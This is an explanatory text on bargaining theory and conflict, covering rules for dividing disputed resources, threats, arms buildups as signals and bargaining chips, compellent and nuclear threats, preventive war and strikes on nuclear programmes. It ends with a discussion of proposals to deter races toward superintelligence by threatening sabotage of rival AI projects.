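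Suppose output is proportional to the square root of the land, and all the land would yield 100. If side 1 would win a war 60% of the time, the fallbacks are 60 for side 1 and 40 for side 2. Their ideal payoffs are about 92 and 80. The second column of the table shows how much land side 1 receives under each rule. The other columns show what happens when two equal sides choose how many guns to have, if output is also proportional to the square root of labour and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the guns. Payoffs in those columns are scaled so that each side would get 100 from an equal division without guns.

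| Rule | Land for a side with a 60% chance of winning | Labour each side spends on guns | Each side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 64% | 45% | 74 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61% | 35% | 81 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58% | 27% | 86 |

If the two sides expected a war, they would each spend half their labour on guns and get a payoff of 50.

Anbarci and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions about farming and fighting, that the rules always rank in this order when the sides are equal. Every rule then gives each side half the land, and another gun reduces output by the same amount, so the rules differ only in how much land the gun would win. Under split-the-surplus, the gun affects the division directly, by raising its owner's fallback and lowering the rival's. Under equal sacrifice, it affects the division only through the ideal payoffs, which change less. As side 1's chance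 of winning rises from 50% to 60%, the gap between the fallbacks grows from 0 to 20, but the gap between the ideal payoffs grows only to 12. Side 1 already has most of the land in its ideal division, so it gains little from the extra land that a weaker rival would give up. The effect of a gun under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is a weighted average of its effects under the other two.

Nash's own solution was too hard to compare with these rules by proof, but in simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

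The paper uses this result to explain why governments condemn threats while continuing to arm. These condemnations could help maintain a norm of giving threats little weight in a settlement, which would make arming less profitable, even though they may look hypocritical. Anbarci and colleagues support this interpretation with quotations from news reports and the Japanese constitution, but they do not test whether countries that follow such a norm buy fewer weapons.

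Anbarci and colleagues found numerically that the ranking can also fail when the sides are unequal, but only if the differences are substantial. In those cases, sometimes no rule was best for both sides, especially if the disputed land mattered little to them. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever best for both.

### When trade is worth more than conquest

In this model, every rule leads to some arming. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, found that a rule can lead to no arming if the two sides are countries that trade with each other after a settlement. Each country uses its part of the disputed resource to make a different good, and both can produce more by combining the two goods than by using only their own. A war would give the winner the whole resource but end the trade.

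If trade more than doubles what the countries can produce from the resource, each would rather have half of it and a trading partner than all of it and no partner. Even in its ideal division, a country would leave its partner more than the partner could expect from a war. The ideal payoffs no longer depend on guns, so under equal sacrifice neither country buys any.

Under Nash's solution, both countries always buy some guns. If trade exactly doubles output, they spend a fifth of their resources on them. Under split-the-surplus with the same gains from trade, each spends a third if both expect the other to arm, but both can stay unarmed if neither expects it. A country that armed alone could claim more of the resource, but its partner would then have too little left to trade. Both can stay unarmed only if trade multiplies output by between two and four. Above four, a country that arms alone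 can take a larger share and still trade enough to come out ahead.

When trade less than doubles output, the countries arm under all three rules, least under equal sacrifice and most under split-the-surplus. Doubling output is a lot to expect from trade with a single partner, so the model is better support for the ranking of the rules than for the prospect of complete disarmament.

### Why the coco value rewards harm

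The choice between these rules makes no difference when the parties can pay each other in money and value it equally. Each party's ideal payoff is then the total minus the other's fallback, so equal sacrifices, equal gains and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule all lead to the same division. Kalai and Kalai show that all the major solutions give the same answer in this case. They call it the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive, and develop it further in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, a 2013 article.

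The calculation splits the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player receives half of their combined profit, so both choose the plan with the highest combined profit. For Ana and Ben, this is worth 340 each. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between their own profit and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Ana gains 100 and Ben loses 100. Adding the two parts gives Ana 440 and Ben 240, the same as before.

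Now suppose Ben finds a way to do $400 of damage to Ana's cart, at no cost and wherever Ana goes. Ana's fallback drops from 300 to −100, and the coco value becomes 240 for Ana and 440 for Ben. Ben gains 200 without damaging the cart, and every further dollar of possible damage would gain Ben another 50 cents, without limit. Ana now gets less than the 300 from competing at the beach, even though Ben would gain nothing by carrying out the damage. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) likewise shows that bargaining from Nash's threats can leave a party worse off than in an ordinary equilibrium without an agreement.

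The coco value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions, and this result comes from the condition that an extra option never leaves a player worse off. Kalai and Kalai defend this condition by arguing that an arbitrator should encourage players to reveal everything they could do, since this helps to find the best joint plan. That is a good reason to reward Ben for finding another place to sell hot dogs, but not for finding a way to wreck a cart, since wrecking a cart can't be part of any good plan.

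Threats are just as important in a related value for games with many players. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) begins with the condition that all players receive the same amount if no group has an effective threat.

### The ROSE value

The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, proposed in 2022, drops the condition that extra options never hurt. It averages the outcomes of two imaginary negotiations, with a different party committing first in each.

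Suppose Ana commits first and chooses the beach. Ben could earn 100 by going there too, so Ana only has to guarantee Ben 100 to send Ben to the airport. Ana keeps the other 580.

If Ben commits first, Ben also chooses the beach. Ana could earn 300 by joining Ben there and only 240 by going to the airport, but the two would earn 440 together if Ana went to the airport. Ben therefore has to pay Ana 60 to go there, which leaves Ben with 140 of the 200 earned at the beach. Ana then suggests that Ben go to the airport, which raises their total to 680. Ben still ends up with 140, and Ana keeps 540.

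On average, Ana gets 560 and Ben gets 120. In general, if T is the largest possible total and S₁ and S₂ are the most that each party could claim by committing first, party 1 receives

½T + ½(S₁ − S₂)

Here that is 340 + ½(580 − 140) = 560.

Under this rule, the $400 of damage doesn't change what Ben can claim. If he commits to the beach and to damaging the cart wherever Ana goes, the most they can earn together falls from $440 to $40. But what Ana could earn alone also falls, from $300 to −$100. Ben can claim the difference between the two, which is still $140.

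A conditional threat still works. Suppose Ben commits to damaging the cart only if Ana comes to the beach. Ana's best response is then to go to the airport and earn 240, so Ben can claim 440 − 240 = 200 instead of 140. The table compares the two rules, with Ana's payoff first.

| Damage Ben can do | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440, 240 | 560, 120 |
| $400 wherever Ana goes | 240, 440 | 560, 120 |
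| $400 only if Ana goes to the beach | 360, 320 | 530, 150 |

Under the ROSE value, the conditional threat gains Ben 30. The ability to do $60 of damage would have gained him just as much, because that is enough to make the beach no better for Ana than the airport. The reward depends on what Ben gets from Ana's response, having the beach to himself, rather than on how badly he could hurt her. But if both parties had enough conditional threats, whichever committed first could get its own way, and the result would be close to tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome.

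The rule also weakens ordinary competition as a source of leverage. Ben would go to the beach even if there were no talks, so the threat is real. Yet Ben gains only 20 from the agreement, while Ana gains 260, so Ben has good reason to prefer a different rule. This rule does reduce wasteful spending, though. The beach permit is now worth only 40 to Ben instead of 160, so Ben would no longer buy it for 100.

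The mathematical case for the ROSE value is incomplete. When one party can act and the other can only pay, it is provably the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including indifference to purely destructive options. When both parties can act, the conditions that single it out are less obvious. For games in which the parties can't pay each other, the proposal does not include a proof that a solution always exists, and some bargaining problems have several, so the parties would have to bargain over which one to use. It is also unclear whether any rule could remove the reward for conditional threats without also forbidding useful conditional offers, such as "I will pay you if you go to the airport", which have much the same form.

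### Would a strong party accept such a rule?

Anbarci and colleagues assume that both sides keep to the rule they expected, but do not model what would enforce it. In the land example, the side with a 60% chance of winning a war gets 58% of the land under equal sacrifice and 64% under split-the-surplus, so once it has its guns, it would rather use split-the-surplus.

One reply is that the stronger side has no better alternative if the weaker side insists on equal sacrifice, because it would get about 76 from the settlement and can expect only 60 from a war. To get more, it has to convince its rival that it would rather fight than accept 76. The outcome then depends on which side can more credibly refuse to yield.

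Equal sides also have a reason to agree on equal sacrifice before they arm, since each gets 86 under that rule and 74 under split-the-surplus. But the agreement creates a commitment problem. A side that could count on its rival to arm lightly, and could then insist on split-the-surplus in the talks, would put about 37% of its labour into guns. This would raise its own payoff from 86 to about 89 and reduce its rival's to 74. The temptation to do this may be easy to resist if the sides arm afresh for each of a series of disputes. A side that breaks the agreement gains about 3 once, but loses about 12 in every later dispute if both sides then return to split-the-surplus.

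This argument is weaker for very unequal sides, because there may be no rule that both prefer, even before they arm. An arbitrator could impose a rule, but one strong enough to do that might also be able to limit the weapons, which would leave the sides with more to share.

Participants in Anbarci and Feltovich's bargaining experiment tended toward an equal split, which gives some idea of how much a norm can influence bargaining without enforcement. The comparison is loose because the participants' fallbacks came from harmless work, not threats. The tendency weakened when an equal split would have left one person worse off than no deal. This suggests that people follow a norm of ignoring fallbacks mainly when the stronger party can still gain from the agreement.

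## Arms buildups as signals, commitments and bargaining chips

In the models so far, a side buys arms to improve its chance of winning a war, and therefore the settlement it can get. A buildup can also help in other ways. Its expense can show a rival how much the side cares about the dispute. Once the side has spent the money, it may prefer fighting to giving in. It can also offer to scrap the weapons in exchange for something else.

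Any government can claim that it would fight for a territory, so the claim alone proves little. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make the claim believable. Leaders can sink costs by taking an expensive step in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by taking a public stand, so that voters or political opponents will punish any retreat.

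Suppose a government spends 30 on a display of force with no military value, hoping that a rival will then hand over a territory. The rival can infer that the territory is worth more than 30 to the government, because otherwise the display would make no sense. But the 30 is gone whatever happens next, so it does not affect the government's decision to fight. The government can change that decision by tying its hands, for example with a public vow to fight if the rival refuses. If a war would leave the government 10 worse off than quietly giving in, it has no reason to fight without a vow. But if its leader would lose 30 by breaking a vow, fighting is the better choice. The leader loses nothing from the vow if the rival yields.

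Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost, one that comes due in instalments and one that the signaller can later reduce. In the paper's experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high.

### Mobilisation that changes the odds

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that military spending is hardly ever a pure sunk cost. Troops at the border are expensive, but they also make their side more likely to win, which makes fighting more attractive to that side and less attractive to its rival.

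In his model, a defender holds a territory and decides how many forces to pay for. A challenger sees this and either leaves the territory alone or pays for forces of its own. If the challenger arms, the defender gives up or stands firm. If the defender stands firm, the challenger backs down or attacks. In a war, each side's chance of winning is almost exactly its share of the forces, and fighting harms both sides beyond what they spent on forces.

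Suppose the territory is worth 60 to the defender and 50 to the challenger, and a war would cost the defender 20 and the challenger 1. If both know this, the defender spends 37 on forces and the challenger leaves the territory alone. Before spending anything, the defender would rather have given up the territory than fought for it, because even the best-prepared war would have left it 2 worse off. Once it has spent 37, it would certainly fight, because giving up would leave it at −37 and fighting at about −5. The challenger would gain nothing by attacking such a large force, so the defender keeps the territory and ends up with 60 − 37 = 23.

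The outcome can be much worse if the defender doesn't know how much the challenger wants the territory. The table shows Slantchev's results when the challenger's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

| Challenger's cost of fighting | Defender's forces | Challenger stays out | War | Defender gives up | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36% | 19% | 45% | 2 |
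| 25 | just under 50 | over 99% | 0% | under 1% | 11 |
| 35 | 7 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 13 |

When fighting costs the challenger only 1, the defender's 25 units deter challengers who value the territory at less than 36. Those who value it at more than 55 buy about 50 units, which is enough to make the defender give up. Challengers in between go to war. One who values the territory at 50 would gain nothing by spending 50 to get it peacefully, but can expect to gain about 3 by buying 10 units and fighting. The defender can work out the challenger's value from the size of its force, but by then the defender has spent too much to back down, even though its arms won't deter the attack.

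A buildup therefore prevents war only if it makes fighting bad enough for the other side. Even when a defender is sure to fight, the challenger may be just as committed. Peace can also require more arms than war, because the challengers who win without fighting buy the largest forces. In a later book, *Military Threats*, Slantchev concludes that military threats can work very well, but a government may find it cheaper to fight than to build a force large enough to make fighting unnecessary.

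The model also allows bluffing, unlike Fearon's. When fighting would cost the challenger 35, the defender buys so few forces that the challenger can make it give up by buying 33 units. About 13% of the challengers who buy 33 units would back down if the defender stood firm. The defender could prevent these bluffs by spending about 28 instead of 7, but the extra spending would exceed the benefit.

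In Slantchev's model, the two sides cannot divide the territory or bargain over it. The model therefore doesn't explain why they would fight rather than settle once each knows what the other wants.

### Weapons as bargaining chips

A government may also build a weapon partly to trade it away. Suppose a missile system makes a rival 40 worse off and is worth 10 to its owner after upkeep. Scrapping it would leave the two sides 30 better off in total. If they split this gain equally, the owner gets concessions worth 10 + 15 = 25, so it profits if it spent less than 25 on the system.

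The trade fails if the owner values the weapon too much or too little. If the weapon is worth 50 to its owner, the rival can't offer enough. If it is worth less than it costs to keep, the rival can refuse the trade and wait for the owner to scrap it.

The United States nearly ran into that second problem in its first strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, which began in November 1969. Three months earlier, President Nixon's missile-defence system, Safeguard, had survived in the Senate by one vote. The administration argued that cancelling it would leave American negotiators with less to trade. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit themselves to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, and to freeze the number of their offensive missile launchers. The United States finished one site, in North Dakota, and closed it within months.

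Soviet negotiators wanted an agreement on defences alone, and the Americans held out until they accepted the freeze as well. This suggests that Safeguard had some value as a bargaining chip. But many American scientists doubted that it would work, and both governments had reason to avoid an expensive race in missile defence. They might have agreed to limit defences without Safeguard.

In December 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet SS-20 missiles, and explicitly tied the deployment to an offer of talks on limiting both. In 1981 the United States proposed that neither side have any such missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. Large protests in Western Europe gave Soviet leaders some reason to hope that the deployment would never happen. When the missiles began to arrive in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. But in the 1987 Intermediate-Range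 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two countries agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles of this range. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

This is the best evidence that bargaining chips can work, because the Soviet Union gave up weapons it had already deployed, on terms close to those it had rejected in 1981. However, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. A different Soviet leader might have kept the SS-20s despite NATO's missiles, and Gorbachev might have given up some of them even if NATO had not deployed its own.

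Other supposed chips stayed in service. Henry Kissinger supported long-range cruise missiles in the early 1970s partly as something to trade, but the armed forces came to value them, and the US Navy still uses the Tomahawk. In 1985 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to pay for more MX missiles by arguing that a refusal would weaken its negotiators in Geneva. The United States deployed 50 and kept the last of them until 2005. In 1986 Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would limit his space-based missile-defence programme to the laboratory, but Reagan refused. The prospect of a trade can thus help a programme win funding even if the government later does not want to give it up.

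The agreements that came out of these trades have since ended. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries had made no formal agreement.

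A new trade would be harder to arrange because the United States also wants limits on China, which has refused to join such talks while its arsenal is much smaller. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole country, which the 1972 treaty would have prohibited. If the United States gave up this defence, Russia and China would both benefit, so each would have reason to leave the concessions to the other.

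### Whether stronger states win more through threats

If arms bring leverage, we might expect stronger states to get their way more often when they threaten force. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened to attack if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them (41.4%).

| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
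|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

The success of threats backed by a show of force fits the idea that costly military moves make threats convincing. But states that are more serious about a threat are also more likely to move troops, and these comparisons don't adjust for that.

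The poor record of stronger states is more surprising. One explanation is that they demand more. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models a challenger that makes a single demand without knowing how much the target fears war. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, and the challenger would win a war half the time. Whoever wins, the challenger would lose 20 from fighting, and the target would lose 10 if it is tough or 20 if it is weak. A tough target would therefore give up 60 to avoid war, and a weak one 70. If there is a 30% chance that the target is tough, the challenger does best to demand 60, which either kind accepts.

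Now suppose the challenger arms until it would win a war 60% of the time at a cost of 10, while war would cost the target either 15 or 30. The challenger could demand 75 without risking war, but it does better by demanding 90 and accepting a 30% chance of war. Its threats now fail more often, but its average payoff rises from 60 to 78, before subtracting the cost of the arms. So a state can have a lot of leverage even if its threats have a low success rate. The data also omit cases in which a weaker state conceded before anyone made a threat.

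### The dispute over nuclear coercion

Nuclear weapons can do more harm than any others, so they are an extreme test of whether the power to hurt brings concessions. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing a state to change its behaviour. In an online debate that year, Sechser and Fuhrmann reported that nuclear-armed states succeeded with 20% of their threats, and other states with more than 30%. They reasoned that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory intact, and that a state would rarely accept the international backlash from using them just to gain something it had always lived without.

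Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He dismissed Sechser's data because they seemed to show that military weakness was an advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the side with more weapons had won only 10 of the 20 crises, and that in some of those it had deterred an attack rather than won a concession. Sechser's model also weakens Kroenig's objection, since stronger states can fail more often because they demand more.

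Most of the cases on both sides of this debate involved no nuclear threat. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found only ten attempts since 1945 to force a change with an explicit or implied nuclear threat. It counted three successes: against Japan in 1945, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. With so few cases, reclassifying one would change the success rate by about ten percentage points.

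Downes and Glaser also argue that states take known weapons into account before entering a crisis. A state that expects to lose stays out, so those that remain tend to be well matched, and the size of their arsenals does little to predict who will win. Arsenals should matter more when a nuclear threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. The version published in 2026, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, keeps this argument. If the argument is right, a nuclear arsenal may bring its owner concessions that never appear in a list of crises.

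### Fear of further demands

A target may also resist a strong challenger because it expects more demands later. When Sechser adds a possible second dispute to his model, a weak target refuses some demands it would otherwise have accepted, because giving in would reveal its weakness. In the example, if the second dispute counts 60% as much as the first after allowing for the chance that it never happens, the most a weak target would give up falls from 90 to 81.

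In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that powerful challengers are more likely to underestimate what a target would lose by appearing weak, and so ask for too much. His main example is the Soviet Union's 1939 demand for Finnish territory and bases. Finland refused, although it was far weaker. The Soviet Union won the war that followed and took more land than it had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died.

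Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offer a simpler explanation, in which the target resists because it expects further demands whether or not it gives in. In 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China demanded recognition of its claim to islands administered by Japan. When China had military superiority in the region, respondents found its threat more believable but were less confident that it would leave American forces alone if the United States gave in. The first effect was about twice as large as the second, and overall respondents were less willing to resist. They were also about 13% less willing to resist if China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam.

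The survey supports the idea that power makes promises of restraint less believable, but not that it makes threats less effective overall. The result could be different for a state whose threats everyone already believes. More arms would then add little to the threat, but would still give the target more reason to fear what the state might do after the target concedes.

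## Investments that shift future power and provoke preventive war

A weapons programme can take years to finish. A rival that expects harsher demands once the programme is complete may attack first, while it still has a good chance of winning. The investing state then faces a war before it has gained any leverage. Political scientists call this a preventive war, one that a state starts to stop another from becoming stronger.

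Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that preventive war can happen even when both sides know each other's strength and intentions and would be better off at peace. The cause is a commitment problem, in which the rising side can't credibly promise not to use its advantage once it is stronger.

### Why the rising side may be unable to buy peace

Suppose two states divide one unit of revenue each period, for example from a disputed oilfield. Each values a unit next period at a fraction d of a unit now. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but a war in any later period with probability p − s. Fighting costs it a one-time amount c, and the winner keeps all the revenue permanently.

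Let d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 1. One unit in every period is then worth 1/(1 − d) = 10 today, so attacking now is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to the declining state.

If s = 0.10, a war next period would be worth only 5 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. Once the rising state is stronger, it has no reason to offer more than that, and 4 next period is worth 3.6 today. The most it can add now is all of this period's revenue, which is 1. The declining state can therefore get at most 4.6 by waiting, and it attacks because war now is worth 5. If s = 0.05, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9(4.5) = 5.05, so the rising state can just avoid a war by giving up nearly all of this period's revenue.

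In general, the declining state attacks if

p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d[(p − s)/(1 − d) − c]

which simplifies to

ds/(1 − d) > 1 − p + (1 − d)c

The left-hand side is what the declining state will lose in later periods by being weaker. The right-hand side is the most it can gain this period by keeping the peace, which is 1 − p more revenue than it could expect from fighting, plus the benefit of delaying the cost of war. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.9 for a shift of 0.10 and 0.45 for a shift of 0.05, and the two sides are equal at a shift of about 0.056.

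If the war also costs the rising state 1, the declining state ends up with 5 and the rising state with 3. A permanent 60:40 division would have given them 6 and 4. The rising state would gladly promise this division, but after a shift of 0.10 it could cut its rival's share to 40% and the rival would still not fight. The declining state fights to avoid having to accept that peace, and as Fearon stresses, it need not fear a later attack.

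As in some models of arming, caring more about the future makes war more likely. If d were 0.5, the declining state would not attack even if it were about to lose all chance of winning a later war.

The speed of the change also matters. If the same loss of 0.10 came in two steps of 0.05, the rising state could avoid war by handing over 95% of the revenue in the first period and 90% in the second. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common element in several explanations of war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in a single period is larger than the total the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell also applies this to first strikes, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first.

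Powell also questions how Fearon counts the cost of war. If states are patient enough, a one-off cost is trivial beside an endless stream of revenue, so even a tiny shift in power could cause a war. If war instead destroys a lasting fraction of the revenue, very patient states would fight only if the shift exceeded 11 percentage points when war destroys a tenth of the revenue, or 25 points when it destroys a fifth. The shift of 0.10 in the example would then be too small to cause a war.

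Germany's fear of Russia before 1914 is Fearon's main historical example. Russia was growing stronger and could not have credibly promised to stay out of the Balkans once it had the power to interfere. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war alone.

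### Bargaining under shifting power in the laboratory

It is hard to measure how much real leaders care about the future, so Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model on 72 students. In each pair, player A offered player B part of one dollar every period. If B refused, a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar for every period the game lasted, at a cost of 20 cents to each. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first period and 70% after that.

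Half of the participants played with a 30% chance that the game would continue after each period, and half with a 70% chance. In theory, A should first offer 73 cents in the shorter games and B should accept, but in the longer games B should refuse any first offer. Participants played a full set of opponents and then repeated the experiment.

| First-period offers that B refused | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
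|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0% | 100% |
| First repetition, all offers | 55% | 54% |
| Second repetition, all offers | 51% | 63% |
| Second repetition, offers of 70 cents or more | 35% | 61% |

The expected difference appeared only once participants had some experience. Even then, it was statistically weak across all offers (p = 0.08), though clear among generous ones. Many refusals in the shorter games probably happened because A offered too little; the average offer was 63 cents in the second repetition. Tingley notes that McBride and Skaperdas, using a different model, also found more conflict when the future mattered more.

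The experiment supports the direction of Fearon's prediction much better than its exact numbers. Because A grew stronger automatically, the experiment also leaves out the decision to invest, which creates many real shifts in power.

### Visible and hidden investments

A state that can choose whether to grow stronger should account for the risk of an attack. In the oilfield example, suppose the investing state makes all the offers and war would also cost it 1. If it doesn't invest, it keeps half of the revenue, because its rival would accept the other half rather than fight. The table shows the investor's expected payoff before subtracting the cost of the programme.

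| Loss of power for the rival | Rival sees the programme in time to attack | Rival finds out too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5.45 |
| 0.10 | 3 (war) | 5.9 |

Neither visible investment is worthwhile here. The larger one starts a war, and the smaller one forces the investor to give up 0.45 of this period's revenue to prevent an attack, which cancels what it gains later. A small visible investment could be worthwhile if the current division already leaves the rival better off than a war would, since the rival may then accept a slightly worse division. An investment is also worthwhile if the investor can hide it or finish it before the rival has time to respond. Mobilising troops as a signal, by contrast, works only if the other side sees it.

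Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, not from economic growth that a state can't easily control. If a rival could see every such investment, the threat of preventive war would deter the large ones and there would be peace. War becomes a danger when a programme might stay hidden, because a state may be tempted to finish its weapons before its rival finds out, and a rival that knows this may attack without proof that a programme exists.

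Suppose peace is worth 6 to the rival if the other state has no secret programme and 3 if it has one, while attacking is worth 5 in either case. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of a programme is above one in three. At that threshold, two out of three attacks would hit a state with no programme. If attacking became easier and its value rose to 5.5, the threshold would fall to one in six. A state that gets better at preventive war can therefore attack more states that have no programme.

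An innocent state could try to avoid a preventive war by admitting weapons inspectors, but inspections can also expose its military secrets. Before the American-led invasion in 2003, Iraq repeatedly turned inspectors away, although it was doing little to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, notes that Saddam Hussein feared inspectors would record the location of his other arms and that his enemies would use the information. Schram doesn't think this fear fully explains why Saddam risked turning inspectors away.

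### Limited strikes instead of war

The declining state may have an option that would harm it less than war, such as bombing a reactor or damaging it with a computer virus. Schram calls this "hassling" and defines it as limited force meant to reduce a shift in power so that the two sides can go on bargaining.

In the oilfield example, suppose a limited strike lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.2 and cuts its future loss of power from 0.10 to 0.02. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9(4.8) − 0.2 = 5.12, which is more than the 5 the state would get from a war, so the strike makes a peaceful division possible again. The investor may also prefer the strike to a war if the damage isn't too great.

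A rival's ability to carry out limited strikes can make investment more attractive. A state may not start building a reactor if it expects an invasion in response, but it may try if it expects to lose only the reactor. In Schram's model, the investor is uncertain how well its rival can carry out such strikes. A publicly known improvement in that ability can then hurt the rival by emboldening the investor. It can also make the rival too predictable to bluff about going to war. In some cases, the rival is better off refusing even a free improvement.

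Schram suggests that this happened with Iraq. In 1998 the United States responded to the exclusion of inspectors with four days of bombing, Operation Desert Fox. Saddam may have expected similar strikes if he remained uncooperative, and so taken a gamble that ended in an invasion. This interpretation of his reasoning fits what he did, but other explanations are possible.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

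Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an air strike in June 1981. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, and inspectors learned the full extent of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult method.

In 2007 Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Syria is not known to have started another. But its civil war began four years later, so it is hard to say how much the raid contributed.

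The attacks on Iran were far larger. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. On 28 February 2026 they began a longer war, partly to prevent an Iranian bomb. The physical damage appears to have lasted. In October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that the agency had seen no repair work at the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

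Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the roughly 90% needed for a weapon, and the IAEA has been unable to check on it since the first campaign. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who say Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. According to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026), three months of the second war had hardly changed the agency's assessment. The uranium had also become a major obstacle in talks to end the war, so it still gave Iran some leverage.

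The strikes have made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025 and says that talks about monitoring can't proceed while it is under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

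Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that a first strike can increase the temptation to strike again if it destroys known facilities but ends inspections. The second war on Iran, which began eight months after the first campaign, fits this pattern, though both attackers had other reasons to fight.

These cases are better evidence of what happens after deterrence fails. They don't show how well the threat of attack deters states, because they leave out any state that decided against building a bomb for fear of an air raid. Bombing destroyed the buildings, but in Iraq and Iran it left the attackers less certain about what remained.

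### Sabotage of a rival's AI projects

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the same commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the oilfield example, if a rival's AI could reduce a state's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to almost zero, the left-hand side of the condition for war would be about 5.4, more than ten times the right-hand side.

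*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a way to prevent such a war. They argue that no major power would let a rival seek dominance through AI, because the rival might succeed or might lose control of its system. Other states would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. To make it more stable, they recommend that states agree on how sabotage would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

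In Schram's terms, this plan would replace preventive war with limited strikes. It has the same weakness, because a leading state that expects a delay at worst may decide that the race is worth the risk.

Critics have also questioned whether rivals could detect a bid for dominance in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that observing rivals reliably is harder than the plan assumes. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what a company is training there or whether its researchers have found a much more efficient method. A rival could therefore miss a real bid or attack a project that posed no threat.

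It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs clearer limits to work as a deterrent. AI may improve in many small steps, and a rival might never find one worth fighting over, just as neither 0.05 step in the oilfield example led to war. A limit set early enough to be safe could also prohibit much ordinary commercial research.

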